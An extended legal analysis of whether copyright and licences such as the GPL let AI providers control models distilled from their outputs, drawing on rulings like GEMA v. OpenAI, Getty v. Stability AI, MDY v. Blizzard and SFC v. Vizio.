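China does require human authorship, but one of its courts has found that a user's prompting met the requirement. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court held that copyright protected an image made with Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator. The user had chosen more than 150 prompts and then adjusted the result, and the court thought these choices reflected the user's personal expression. The U.S. Copyright Office notes that the decision isn't a binding precedent in China. The ruling would also be hard to apply to 50,000 answers that each came from a single question. The court named the user as the author, so the ruling doesn't help the company that supplied the model.

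Other governments fall between these positions. Under Japan's guidelines, protection depends on how detailed the prompts were, how many attempts the user made, how the user selected among the results and any later changes. Under South Korea's guidance, protection covers only the parts that a human has altered, or a creative selection and rearrangement of the output. Most EU member states say that AI-generated content may qualify for protection only if the human input was significant.

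### 50,000 answers, raw and edited

If a customer in the United States asks a closed model 50,000 questions and posts the unedited answers, probably nobody owns those answers, apart from any passages that repeat human writing. The customer may own her more inventive prompts, since a prompt can have its own copyright, but probably not a plain question like "What is 17 times 24?" Someone who downloads the answers can copy them all and train on them without a copyright licence. Monash Lens reaches the same conclusion about training on the outputs of Claude or GPT. Even if the provider had labelled every answer "not for weapons research", copyright law would not require the downloader to comply.

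Now suppose she reads all 50,000, keeps the 5,000 she finds clearest and funniest, arranges them as a course and rewrites 1,000 of them in her own words. She probably has a copyright in the selection and arrangement, and another in the wording she added. The other 4,000 answers remain unprotected as individual texts. The U.S. Copyright Office made the same distinction for the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn*, protecting the author's selection and arrangement of the words and pictures but not the AI-generated pictures themselves.

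A downloader who copies the whole course therefore needs her permission, unless an exception such as fair use applies, but someone who takes a few dozen of the unedited answers probably doesn't need it. To register the course, she must disclaim the AI-generated text if there is more than a trivial amount of it. The U.S. Copyright Office says it has registered thousands of works made with AI.

Most distillation datasets don't get this kind of attention. Their developers often use a program to delete wrong answers, or a second model to rewrite clumsy ones, and neither adds a human author. Henderson and Lemley similarly doubt that automated filtering of web-scraped training data is creative enough for copyright, and would limit any protection to deliberate, individual decisions about what to keep. A developer with an unusual filter might have an argument for protection, but removing incorrect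 sums isn't a creative choice.

Even the hand-edited course does little for the provider, because the customer owns the copyright. She could release it for non-commercial use only, and that condition could bind a stranger who copies it. The provider couldn't add a ban on weapons work without her. It could make customers promise to attach its restrictions to anything they publish, and her copyright would then extend those restrictions to strangers. But only she would be entitled to sue them for infringement, and she might have no interest in doing so. Whether the finished student infringes her copyright is a separate question from whether copying the dataset does.

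### Copyright in weights

The licences of open-weight models cover little besides the weights, which black-box distillation doesn't copy. Henderson and Lemley think copyright probably doesn't protect weights in most cases.

One is the lack of a human author. Developers choose the data and the training method, and an algorithm then sets the model's weights, which are billions of numbers. For example, to give a model a political outlook, developers collect texts that express it and train the model until its answers shift. Nobody decides what any given weight should be. Henderson and Lemley consider developers at least as far removed from the weights as someone who writes a prompt is from the resulting picture. Engineers can edit some behaviours directly, but training determines most of a model's behaviour.

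The other reason is that weights are functional. The Copyright Act excludes any "procedure, process, system, [or] method of operation" from protection, and weights are in effect a procedure for turning inputs into outputs. Courts have often refused to protect the purely functional parts of software.

A developer could counter that copyright protects object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, even though people can't read it. In *Apple v. Franklin* (1983) an appeals court treated copying it as infringement. In the cases about functional software, the defendants generally copied only some element of a program, such as its interface, whereas someone who downloads a model copies the entire file. The developer could add that the Act defines a computer program as instructions used "to bring about a certain result", which is a fair description of weights.

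Henderson and Lemley reply that object code is usually a translation of source code that a programmer wrote. Training doesn't translate any such text. They seem right to me about authorship, and even if a model fit the definition of a program, it would still lack an author.

The best case for some copyright protection of a model's weights rests on the training data. US law has no separate right in databases, but it does protect a creative selection of material. A developer who picked or wrote each training example by hand could claim that the weights embody those choices. The claim is much weaker for a model trained on whatever a program could scrape from the web. Even protection for a hand-picked dataset might not extend to the weights, because a model doesn't store its training examples in the order and form in which somebody arranged them. Any copyright that survived these objections would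 be thin, meaning it would only stop people from copying the weights file or something very close to it. It wouldn't cover a student model trained from other weights, because that model contains none of the teacher's numbers.

If weights have no copyright, an open-weight licence is only a contract. Henderson and Lemley say that copyleft then becomes "relatively meaningless", because it relies on copyright to bind each new recipient. The same goes for OpenRAIL's use restrictions. If a licensee gives the weights to a friend without mentioning the licence, the licensee has broken the contract, but the friend never agreed to it and needs no permission to copy the file. Human-written software that comes with the weights can still be copyrighted, though the friend may be able to run the model with other software.

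Meta has tried to use copyright to control copies of its weights. In March 2023 it sent takedown requests for unofficial copies of Llama under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which lets copyright owners ask websites to remove infringing material. According to Henderson and Lemley, Meta gave up as the copies spread and recipients began to contest the requests.

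## Whether a model trained on outputs is a derivative work

A student model usually isn't a derivative work of the teacher's answers it was trained on, even if somebody owns the copyright in those answers and the developer copied them without permission. The owner might be a customer who rewrote and arranged a few thousand answers as a course or, in Britain, possibly the provider. The main exception is a student that has memorised some of the answers, and even then the owner's rights extend only to the memorised text. If the whole student were a derivative work, the owner could set conditions on copying and distributing it, and those conditions would bind people who had never dealt with the owner.

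### What a derivative work takes

The US Copyright Act defines a derivative work as one "based upon" an earlier work, such as a translation or a film of a novel. In ordinary English, a model trained on another model's outputs is based upon them. But a claimant must usually also show that the new work is substantially similar to the original elements of the old one, as the US Justice Department noted in a court filing reproduced in The Intercept's *Intercept Copyright Lawsuit* (2026). Copyright does not protect facts, ideas, methods, styles or genres, and the Department cited an appeals court's remark that no poet can own the form of the sonnet or the limerick.

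Suppose a teacher model explains long division by working through an example, checking the result and ending with a joke. A student model can learn to do the same without taking anything that copyright protects, as long as it doesn't copy the teacher's jokes. In Hasan's experiment with Qwen and Llama, the students' answers moved closer in meaning to the teachers', but two texts can mean nearly the same thing without sharing any protected wording.

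A provider might instead claim that the student derives from the teacher model. It would first have to show that copyright protects the teacher's weights, which is doubtful, and then that the student's weights are similar, though the two sets may have nothing in common. Fenwick's *DeepSeek, Model Distillation, and the Future of AI IP Protection* notes that a student can have an entirely different architecture from its teacher. The provider could also argue that the student copies the provider's creative selection of training data. Variant's *License to Distill*, an analysis from an investment firm, counters that a model's outputs don't reveal which works the provider chose or how it organised them.

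### Training copies, memorised text and learned behaviour

A developer who trains a student model on another model's answers copies those answers, whatever the student learns. If copyright protects the answers and no exception applies, she infringes by copying them during training. Someone who later downloads the student copies the answers only if the student contains them.

It may have memorised a few, and whoever shares its weights may then be sharing those answers too.

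Everything else the student model has learned, such as how to set out a proof or when to ask for more detail, is behaviour, which copyright does not protect. Yet this behaviour is what the developer wanted from the teacher model and what the provider most wants to control.

### The Munich ruling on song lyrics

GEMA, a German collecting society for music, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled that OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o contained copies of the lyrics. OpenAI didn't dispute that it had trained on them. GEMA's lawyers had asked the chatbot simple questions, such as what a named song's lyrics were, and it had returned altered but recognisable versions without searching the web.

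OpenAI argued that users can steer a chatbot into producing almost any text. It demonstrated this with 13 riddles whose combined answers made up lines from two of the songs. The court thought the riddles helped GEMA's case, because GEMA's own questions had not involved such elaborate steering. It also ruled out chance as the explanation for GEMA's results, given the length and complexity of the lyrics.

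In *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), LG München I held that a copy needn't be stored in an identifiable part of the model. An MP3 file discards much of a recording and is still a copy of it. Similarly, it was enough that the model's parameters let it generate the lyrics in recognisable form. OpenAI argued that the parameters merely reflected relationships between words that the model had learned from all its training data, but the court replied that this description made no difference if the model could reproduce the lyrics.

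German law has a text and data mining exception that lets developers copy works to analyse them for patterns, unless the owner has reserved the right. The court held that this exception covered the copies needed to assemble the training data but not the lyrics retained in the model, because retaining a whole lyric goes beyond extracting information from it. It added that copyright does not protect the uncreative information in a work.

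That last point favours distillers. A student that learns arithmetic from 50,000 answers has mostly extracted information. The answers' owner could try GEMA's method of asking the student simple questions and comparing its replies with the teacher's, but a match would often prove nothing, because any competent model will answer "What is 17 times 24?" with 408. The owner would need long, distinctive answers that the student repeats almost word for word. The court cited research showing that models mainly memorise text that appears many times in their training data, but a distillation dataset may contain each answer only once.

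The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics in its models and, separately, to stop reproducing them in answers, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. Filtering the chatbot's answers might satisfy the second order, but it would leave the copy in the weights. A copyright owner who proved that a student model had memorised its texts could therefore force the developer to alter or withdraw the model, even if the order covered only those texts.

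German scholars disagree about the ruling. Förster (2026) reports that Hofmann finds it convincing at its core, while Peukert objects that a model's parameters don't represent any particular work. Wyczik, in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, argues that the court mistook incidental memorisation for copying. These objections have some force when text emerges only after elaborate prompting, but less when a model returns lyrics requested by title. OpenAI has appealed, and Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court.

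The same regional court followed its earlier reasoning in *GEMA v. Suno* on 31 July 2026. GEMA had used Suno's music generator to produce songs with recognisable elements of six well-known works. Suno objected that GEMA had narrowed its prompts on purpose. Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* (2026) reports that GEMA entered the same prompt up to 176 times for a single work, supplying the lyrics, title and style but no melody. The court didn't regard the repetition as steering the output. Morrison Foerster expects this finding to be a focus of any appeal.

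### The English ruling on photographs

A week before the first Munich judgment, the English High Court reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. Getty Images had sued Stability AI, which had trained the image generator Stable Diffusion on Getty's photographs. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd* explains that Getty dropped its main claim during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. Getty also dropped its claims about the model's outputs.

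Getty was left with a claim for secondary infringement, which covers people who import or deal in infringing copies made by someone else. Getty had to show that Stable Diffusion was an "article" and an "infringing copy", and that Stability AI knew this or had reason to believe it. The claim failed because the judge found the model stored none of the photographs. IRIS Merlin (2026) quotes her description of the weights as "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt".

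The rulings conflict less than they seem to. The Munich court had evidence about nine lyrics and made no finding that the models contained the rest of their training data. Getty's case didn't depend on the model storing any photograph. The courts do appear to disagree about whether learned patterns can themselves be a copy. In Munich, OpenAI described its parameters much as the English judge described Stable Diffusion's weights, but the Munich court thought the description irrelevant.

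Getty's appeal could matter more for distillation than the original ruling. Getty argues that making the weights would have infringed copyright if Stability AI had done it in Britain (Adde, *Getty Images v Stability AI*, 2026), and that an "infringing copy" therefore needn't contain an actual copy (Tobitt, 2025). The High Court judge who gave permission to appeal said the point had "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models. Getty was to put its case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026 (Pinsent Masons, *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*, 2026).

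If Getty wins, a student model trained abroad on unlicensed copies of protected answers might be an infringing copy when someone imports it into Britain, even if it has memorised nothing. Britain is also where a provider is most likely to own the answers. The importer would still have to know, or have reason to believe, that the model was an infringing copy, but a provider could try to establish this knowledge by sending the importer a letter.

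The EU Court of Justice may settle part of the German dispute in *Like Company*, a news publisher's case against Google. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the court has suggested Google could be liable for Gemini answers that infringe copyright. The opinion doesn't bind the court, and it helps the owners of reproduced text more than a provider whose rival trained a model on its outputs but doesn't reproduce their wording.

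### The Linux kernel as a model

*GPL2 kernel source as an MIT-licensed model*, a post by mjbommar on an Open Source Initiative forum, describes an extreme case of memorisation. mjbommar trained a model with 5 million parameters to memorise and emit version 1.0 of the Linux kernel, released in 1994. The kernel is under the GPL, a copyleft licence, but the model's weights are on Hugging Face under the MIT licence. The post objected to a draft definition of open-source AI because this model satisfied it despite being just a compressed form of the kernel. It asked whether someone could drop 5 per cent of a program's files, compress the rest and choose a new licence for the result.

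Storing the kernel's text as weights shouldn't change the licence obligations attached to it. Even the English judge's description fits this model badly, because the only pattern it has learned is the kernel. The example is good evidence that weights can contain a copy and that a new licence label doesn't remove the old obligations.

One poster trained a model to repeat a single text and called it an exaggerated toy example. That experiment isn't evidence that a distilled model is a derivative work. Distillation has failed if the student model can only recite its training data. A student trained on a coding model's answers, for example, is supposed to write programs that appear in none of them.

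Suppose a developer who has never seen the kernel distills this small model by prompting it, saving the source code it outputs and training a second model to output the same code. The second model contains the kernel too, so anyone who distributes it still has to comply with the GPL. The GPL's conditions survive distillation because the first model's outputs were copies of the kernel. But the right to enforce those conditions belongs to the kernel's authors, and whoever trained the first model gains no rights over the second.

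This could happen on a smaller scale with ordinary models. In a follow-up, the poster gave an example of GPT-4o reproducing code from a Linux file. A student trained on many such answers might memorise GPL code without its developer noticing. The GPL could then bind whoever distributes the student, even though the teacher's own terms do not.

### Fair use rulings so far

In the United States, a developer who copies protected answers may still have a defence in fair use, which allows some copying without the owner's permission. Courts weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the defendant took and the effect on the work's market. If training on the answers is fair use, the developer doesn't need a licence, so breaching a licence condition can't make the training an infringement.

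Trial judges have disagreed about whether training qualifies as fair use. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* (2025), a judge rejected a fair use defence from a company that had used summaries from Westlaw, a legal database, to train a competing search tool. The case was before a federal appeals court in September 2026 (Sag, 2026, *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*).

AI developers did better in two California cases in June 2025. The judge in *Bartz v. Anthropic* called training on books "transformative—spectacularly so", but didn't excuse Anthropic for building a library of pirated copies. In *Kadrey v. Meta* the judge ruled for Meta but suggested that most developers would have to pay for training material, because their models could flood the market with competing works. Sag points out that this "market dilution" theory wasn't necessary to the decision.

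The Munich court also applied US law in the Suno case and rejected fair use, largely because the model could produce music substantially similar to the originals. The claimants in the Californian cases hadn't shown such similarity. A ruling is also due in the litigation by the *New York Times* and other publishers against OpenAI. Cleary Gottlieb's *The Open Questions in US Generative AI Copyright Litigation* (2026) predicted that the court would consider fair use that August, but the court had not decided the issue when the Justice Department intervened on 1 September.

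### The consistency argument

AI companies claim the right to train on other people's writing without permission but forbid others from training on their models' outputs. *Live by the free-content-for-training sword*, a blog post from January 2025, made this complaint just after DeepSeek released R1. The corresponding legal argument is that if copying a novel to train a model is fair use, copying a chatbot's answer for the same purpose should be too. The argument for fair use may be even stronger for the chatbot's answer because, unlike the novel, it may have no human author.

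The Justice Department's statement in the OpenAI litigation supports this argument, though it doesn't discuss distillation. It told the court that training on copyrighted text is fair use and that courts should judge training separately from the model's later outputs. In its view, training copies serve a new purpose and aren't shown to the public, and competition from a model's answers counts against fair use only if the answers replace protected expression. It gave the example of Joan Didion, who typed out Hemingway's stories as a teenager to learn how the sentences worked but didn't owe him anything for the books she later wrote.

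A developer accused of infringing copyright by distillation could use almost all of this in her defence. She could argue that she copied the answers to teach a model how to write such answers, that the training revealed none of them to the public, and that the student model now produces its own wording. But as Sag says, the judge is free to ignore the statement.

Eight days after the Justice Department's filing, American security agencies published their advisory against Chinese distillation. *The AI Model Distillation Paradox* (Klaassen, 2026) argues that Washington can't call one kind of training fair use and distillation a "malicious attack". It isn't clear that Washington had a single position, since *Scoop* (Fischer and Flynn, 2026) reports that the filing surprised key agencies. The positions are also legally compatible, because the agencies complained of breached terms, and a person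 can breach terms without infringing copyright.

### Which replies concern copyright

Those who distinguish distillation attacks from legitimate use often point to how distillers obtain the answers. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the policy institute IAPS, bases the distinction on the intent to extract capabilities in violation of the provider's terms. This is an argument about contract. A developer who also lied to open accounts may face other claims, but the lies don't make a student model's learned behaviour protected expression.

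A provider's technical blocks might affect whether a developer could lawfully copy its model's answers for training. The Munich court held that Suno couldn't rely on the data-mining exception because it had bypassed YouTube's technical protection and so lacked lawful access to the recordings. A German court might treat a developer who evaded a provider's blocks the same way, if the answers were protected at all. The Munich judges also considered the unlawful source of Suno's copies when they applied US fair use law. The argument that unlawful access should count against a developer is awkward for some of the companies making it, such as Anthropic, which obtained pirated books.

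Market substitution is more clearly a copyright argument. A student model may do the same job as its teacher at a lower price, whereas nobody uses a chatbot as a direct replacement for a particular novel. *Ross* supports this argument because the judge gave weight to the company's effort to build a competitor to Westlaw. If the appeals court upholds that reasoning, distillation could be harder to defend than training on books.

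The Justice Department would answer that the law protects the wording of the teacher's answers, not the provider's share of the market for answering questions. A student that takes customers by writing its own answers doesn't replace protected expression. A provider could invoke the market dilution theory from *Kadrey*, but authors and publishers could then use the same theory against the provider's own training. The provider would also have to argue that a model trained on text retains protected expression from it, as authors do when they sue AI companies.

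National security has little to do with whether a student model takes protected expression, since that doesn't depend on its developer's nationality. The Justice Department did warn that a licensing requirement would give an advantage to "foreign adversaries who are not so encumbered". It also noted that courts can consider the public benefits of copying, so a judge might in theory consider the public harm from a dangerous student. The Frontier Model Forum's concern that capabilities can pass to a student without the teacher's safety measures is also separate from copyright, because a developer with full permission to train on the teacher's answers could produce a student that lacks the same safeguards.

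## What the GPL cases show about conditions that follow copies

The GNU General Public License (GPL) is the best-tested example of software terms that reach people who never dealt with the author. Courts in the United States, Germany and France have enforced it, or licences like it, with injunctions and damages. In nearly all of these cases, though, the defendant had copied the author's code. A student model trained on a teacher's answers normally contains nothing copied from the teacher, so a provider that wants the same control over the student could not rely on copying, the main basis for enforcing the GPL.

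### How the licence reaches a stranger

Suppose Ann writes a program and publishes it under version 2 of the GPL. Ben puts the program in a router and sells the router to Carla, who wants to sell copies of its software. Carla has never heard of Ann, but copyright still forbids her to sell copies without permission, and the only permission available is the GPL. Under the GPL, each person who receives a copy also receives a new licence from the original author, so Carla's permission comes directly from Ann. Carla can either pass on the source code and the same licence with her copies or not distribute any.

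Ann therefore doesn't have to prove that Carla agreed to anything. Nobody has to accept the GPL, but nothing else allows them to modify or distribute the program. If Ann sues, she has to show that she owns the copyright and that Carla distributed copies. Carla then needs a licence as her defence, and she has none if she ignored the GPL's terms. WilmerHale's *Second Injunction Enforcing GPL Issued in Germany* explains that a breach ends the licensee's rights automatically. Carla's customers keep their rights as long as they comply.

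The GPL lets anyone run a program for any purpose. Its duties apply when someone copies, modifies or distributes the program, and those acts need the author's permission anyway. Acceptable-use terms, by contrast, restrict what people do with software they already have.

### Jacobsen v. Katzer: conditions and promises

Robert Jacobsen published software for controlling model trains under the Artistic License, an open-source licence unrelated to the GPL. Matthew Katzer copied some of the files into a commercial product. According to Stanford CIS (2008), a university centre on internet law, Katzer didn't describe his changes to the files or include the licensing information, although the licence required both. The trial court thought this was at most a breach of contract and refused a preliminary injunction.

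In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), an appeals court set that decision aside. The court relied on the licence's wording to decide whether Katzer had broken conditions of his permission to copy or only separate promises (covenants). According to Filewrapper, an intellectual property blog, the licence called its terms "conditions" and allowed copying "provided that" the user met them. California contract law treats "provided that" as creating a condition, so Katzer was infringing if he had not met the terms.

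This distinction matters because it affects the remedies. Brooks Pierce's *Federal Circuit Says "Open Source" Licenses Are Enforceable Under Copyright Law* points out that a copyright claim made an injunction easier to get and made statutory damages and legal fees possible. Jacobsen gave his software away, so contract damages for a missing notice might have been almost nothing. The appeals court recognised that people who publish free software still have economic interests in it, such as their reputation and improvements users send back.

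The trial judge again refused Jacobsen a preliminary injunction in 2009 because he hadn't shown that he was likely to suffer irreparable harm. The parties settled in 2010, and Katzer agreed to pay $100,000 and to stop copying the software.

A provider could easily borrow the wording and license its model "provided that" nobody uses the model, or any student trained on it, to design weapons. *Jacobsen* would help the provider argue that this is a condition, but a later case suggests that the wording alone isn't enough.

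### MDY v. Blizzard: a link to copyright

MDY Industries sold Glider, a program that automatically played the early levels of the online game *World of Warcraft*. The game's terms of use banned such bots. Blizzard, which owned the game, argued that players who used Glider broke the conditions of their licence and therefore infringed copyright, because their computers copied the game into memory whenever they played. It also argued that MDY was liable for helping them. Blizzard won a judgment of $6.5 million.

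The Ninth Circuit reversed that judgment in *MDY Industries, LLC v. Blizzard Entertainment, Inc* (2010). Proskauer's *Ninth Circuit Rules on License Conditions Versus Contract Covenants* (2011) reports that the court required a link, or "nexus", between the condition and one of copyright's exclusive rights, such as copying or altering the work. Using Glider neither copied nor altered the game's software, so the ban on bots was only a covenant. The judges feared that software owners could otherwise designate "any disfavored conduct during software use as copyright infringement" (quoted in *MDY v. BLIZZARD*, a mailing-list post by Terekhov, 2010). Blizzard kept a separate claim about getting round its technical protections, according to Entertainment Law Matters' *World of Warcraft Bots Do Not Infringe Video Game Developers Copyright*.

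Another appeals court had illustrated the distinction in 2005 with the example of a licence that allows one copy of a book and forbids reading the last ten pages. A licensee who makes a hundred copies infringes copyright, but one who makes a single copy and reads to the end only breaches a contract, because copyright doesn't restrict reading.

*MDY* is a problem for acceptable-use terms even before anyone distils a model. Suppose a criminal downloads an open-weight teacher and uses it to write fraudulent emails. Her computer copies the weights into memory, just as the players' computers copied the game. But writing the emails does not exercise any exclusive right in the weights. Under *MDY* the ban on fraud is therefore probably a promise, even if the licence calls it a condition and even if copyright protects the weights, which is doubtful. The developer might do better by terminating her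 licence, since she would not have permission to make any copies afterwards.

A ban on training competing models has the same weakness. The licensee copies the teacher's answers and trains another model on them, and neither step copies the teacher's weights any more than ordinary use does.

A flow-down clause can pass the test when it applies to copies of the teacher. If a licence lets people distribute the weights provided that they attach certain restrictions, someone who leaves the restrictions out has distributed the weights without permission, and distribution is one of copyright's exclusive rights. The GPL works the same way. This reasoning doesn't cover a student trained from other weights, because distributing the student isn't distributing the teacher.

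*MDY* binds federal trial courts in California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters. Courts in other circuits can disagree with it. The judges allowed that non-payment might count as infringement, even though paying a fee has no obvious link to copying. The decision contains no comparable exception for dangerous uses.

### Welte v. Sitecom: an injunction in Germany

Harald Welte led netfilter/iptables, a project that made GPL software for filtering network traffic. Sitecom sold a wireless router containing the software. According to otp.sg's *GNU General Public License under German Law*, the manufacturer also offered the router's firmware on its website without the source code and refused to sign a declaration that it would stop breaching the GPL.

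In April 2004 a Munich court barred Sitecom from distributing the router until it complied with the GPL. Sitecom challenged the order and lost in May (gpl-violations.org, *Sitecom appeal against preliminary injunction turned down*, 2004). Höppner (2004), in *The GPL prevails*, describes the decision as the first judgment on many long-debated questions about the licence. The same regional court ruled on GPT-4 and song lyrics two decades later.

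The court held that publishing software under the GPL does not waive copyright in it, and that Sitecom's breach had ended its right to use the code. Arguing that the licence was invalid would not have helped Sitecom, because it would then have had no permission to distribute the software.

Unlike a GPL defendant, who needs the licence to be valid, a distiller usually benefits if the provider's terms are void. She may lose the right to use the provider's service, but she can still train on the answers she already has, unless some other law prevents it.

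Sitecom could obey the injunction by removing Welte's code and selling a different router. The court didn't order the company to publish any source code. Likewise, the developer of a student model that had memorised GPL code could retrain it without that code and publish it under any terms she liked.

### Contract claims and damages

*Artifex v. Hancom* (2017) concerned Ghostscript, a program that processes PDF and PostScript files. Artifex let people use it for free under the GPL or pay for a commercial licence. Hancom, a South Korean software company, built Ghostscript into its word processor without paying, and allegedly without publishing its source code as the GPL required. Artifex sued for copyright infringement and breach of contract.

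Hancom objected that it had never signed a contract. A federal judge in California let the contract claim go ahead because Hancom had used Ghostscript without a commercial licence and had stated publicly that it used the program under the GPL. At this early stage, that was enough to suggest that Hancom had accepted the terms. The judge also rejected Hancom's argument that copyright law displaced the contract claim, and later accepted that a jury could base damages on the price of a commercial licence. The parties settled before trial.

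A company that sells permission to distil its model could use *Artifex* to calculate its loss, but this is harder for a company that never sells such permission. The court in *Artifex* found a possible contract in what Hancom did with Ghostscript and said about it. The same reasoning doesn't show that someone who downloads a file of model-written answers from a stranger has accepted any terms, because she hasn't used the provider's service or claimed its permission.

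The small French software company Entr'Ouvert wrote Lasso, a library that lets people use one login for several services, and offered it under the GPL or a paid licence. The telecoms company Orange used Lasso in a system for a French government portal. Entr'Ouvert sued in France in 2011, claiming that Orange had breached the GPL, and the case lasted more than a decade.

The Paris courts at first treated the dispute as contractual and refused to consider copyright infringement. France's highest civil court overturned that decision in 2022. In February 2024 the Paris Court of Appeal found infringement and awarded damages that included €500,000 for lost income and €150,000 for moral harm, a French category that covers injury to reputation. So a GPL author can win substantial damages as well as an injunction. But if a provider needed thirteen years to get a judgment against the developer of a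 student model, newer models would have long since replaced the ones in dispute.

### Software Freedom Conservancy v. Vizio: enforcement by buyers

In all the cases above, the people suing held rights in the software. Software Freedom Conservancy, an American non-profit, is instead trying to enforce the GPL as a customer. It bought a Vizio television that contains Linux and other GPL software, asked for the source code and, it says, never received all of it. It sued in a California state court in October 2021. It says it wants the source code and has not asked for money.

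The group mainly argues that it is a third-party beneficiary, meaning an outsider whom the parties to a contract intended to benefit. On this view, Vizio made a contract with the software's authors when it used their code, and people who buy its televisions can enforce that contract. Vizio replied that the GPL is purely a copyright licence and moved the case to federal court. A federal judge sent it back to state court in May 2022, according to *SFC v. Vizio remanded back to California state courts*, a report on the Linux news site LWN. The state court let the contract claim proceed in December 2023, according to DLA Piper's *SFC v. Vizio survives motion for summary judgment on third-party beneficiary issue* (2024).

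In *Software Freedom Conservancy, Inc. vs. Vizio, Inc* (2024), the Orange County Superior Court set out California's test for when an outsider can sue to enforce a contract. The outsider must show that she would benefit from the contract, that a motivating purpose of the parties was to benefit her, and that letting her sue fits the contract's objectives and the parties' reasonable expectations. Vizio disputed only the third requirement.

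The non-profit relied on the GPL's text, which requires distributors to make sure that recipients "receive or can get the source code". Vizio answered with statements from the Free Software Foundation, which wrote the licence, that only copyright holders can enforce it. Vizio also cited a 2012 remark by the non-profit's Bradley Kuhn that "the parties who may enforce are copyright holders". The non-profit objected that these statements appeared long after the licence and aren't part of it. The judge decided that the evidence conflicted and refused to rule for either side without a trial.

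In February 2026 the judge again left the question to a jury. Baker Botts' *When Consumers Enforce Open Source* reports that the jury will also consider whether Vizio made a contract directly with the non-profit, regardless of what the GPL's drafters intended. The television's menu allegedly offered source code to anyone who asked, and the non-profit says one of its employees accepted through customer support.

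Vizio won a narrower point in between, when the Orange County Superior Court held in *Software Freedom Conservancy, Inc. vs. Vizio, Inc* (2025) that version 2 of the GPL doesn't require Vizio to let owners reinstall modified software while keeping the television working properly. The licence does require Vizio to provide the scripts that control "compilation and installation", but the judge thought this was only so people could reuse the code elsewhere. The judge refused to imply a duty about reinstallation that the drafters could have written into the licence. The Conservancy says it never argued that modified televisions had to keep working.

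A court that read a provider's terms this literally would probably not extend a restriction on using its "services" to a student model that the terms never mention.

Nobody has yet won on the main question. In June 2026 the trial was scheduled for 10 to 19 August, according to Torque News' *TV Open Source Trial Could Shape Whether Car Owners Can Demand Dashboard*. The Software Freedom Conservancy's case page now lists the case as ongoing, with a trial date of "late 2026".

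### The GPL's rule on program output

The Free Software Foundation wanted the GPL to reach as far as copyright allowed, but the licence doesn't cover everything people make with GPL software. Version 2 covers a program's output "only if its contents constitute a work based on the Program". A novel written in a GPL word processor isn't covered, because it contains none of the word processor's code. The Foundation explains in its guidance that copyright generally gives a program's author no say over what users produce with it from their own data.

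Some programs do copy part of themselves into their output. Bison, a GNU tool, takes a formal description of a language's grammar and writes a parser, which is a program that reads text in that language. Bison copies much of each parser from a handwritten skeleton. Because of this copying, people could once use Bison's parsers only in free software.

The Foundation later added an exception that lets people distribute programs containing the skeleton under any terms they choose, unless the program is itself a parser generator that uses the skeleton for the same purpose. This looks a lot like a provider's ban on training competing models, since users can do almost anything with the output except build a rival from it. But the Foundation can enforce its limit against strangers because they are copying its code, so it can't stop anyone from writing a rival to Bison with a different skeleton.

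GCC, the GNU compiler, has a similar exception. It translates source code into machine code and often adds routines from its own library, for jobs such as arithmetic that a processor can't do directly. People may distribute the compiled program under terms of their choice, as long as they didn't compile it by combining GCC with GPL-incompatible software. The Foundation wanted to discourage proprietary add-ons to GCC, and a few copied routines allowed it to influence how people build their own programs.

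A teacher model's answer is more like a novel written in a GPL-licensed word processor than a parser generated by Bison, because it contains none of the teacher's weights or code. The GPL's test is what the output contains, regardless of how much work the program did. The comparison therefore holds even though a teacher generates nearly every word of its answer and a word processor contributes almost nothing to a novel. The teacher's contribution counts only if it includes material whose copyright the provider owns, and ordinary model-written answers don't include any.

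A provider could try to imitate Bison's skeleton by adding a paragraph written by its staff to every answer. Anyone who copied the complete answers would then copy the provider's text too. But a distiller could delete that paragraph before training and lose nothing she wanted, whereas a Bison parser won't run without its skeleton.

### Rewriting copyleft code with AI

AI models have made it much easier to reproduce what a program does without copying its code. The dispute over chardet, a Python library that guesses a text file's character encoding, tested whether copyleft can survive this. Mark Pilgrim wrote the original, which was available under the LGPL, a less restrictive variant of the GPL. In March 2026 chardet's longtime maintainer, Dan Blanchard, released a version he rewrote with Anthropic's Claude and put it under the permissive MIT licence. The new version kept the library's name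 and could replace the old one.

Pilgrim objected that Blanchard had no right to change the licence. In a traditional clean-room rewrite, one team studies a program and describes what it does, and another team that has never seen the code writes a new program from that description. Blanchard had worked on chardet for years, so he couldn't claim that kind of separation. He answered that he had started from an empty repository and told Claude not to base its work on LGPL code. A similarity checker found that files in the new version matched those in the previous release by at most about 1.3 per cent.

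Developers use clean rooms because they are good evidence against copying, though copyright law doesn't require them. Blanchard offered the similarity scores as a substitute. The scores are fairly persuasive evidence that the code's wording wasn't copied, but less persuasive about its structure, which copyright can sometimes protect. The old chardet may also have been in Claude's training data, so starting from an empty repository doesn't prove that the new code was independent of it.

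If the new version copied protected parts of the old one, the LGPL still applies to it. Otherwise it does not, even though the new library does the same job under the same name. The MIT licence may then have little to apply to either, because nobody owns the copyright in code that Claude wrote without enough human authorship.

A distiller has a stronger legal position than Blanchard. Pilgrim could point to copyrighted code written by people, whereas a model provider usually has no copyright in the model's answers. If Blanchard's rewrite was lawful, it is hard to see why training a student model on unowned answers would infringe. But a ruling against Blanchard wouldn't show that distillation infringes, because it would depend on what he had copied from the old code.

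The litigation over GitHub's Copilot also concerns open-source code and AI, but it has clarified less about copyleft than people expected. Copilot is a coding assistant that GitHub built with OpenAI and trained on public code, much of it under licences that require users to credit the authors. In November 2022 a group of programmers sued, alleging that Copilot reproduced their code without the required credit. They relied largely on a law against removing copyright information and on breach of the open-source licences, and did not make an ordinary claim of copyright infringement.

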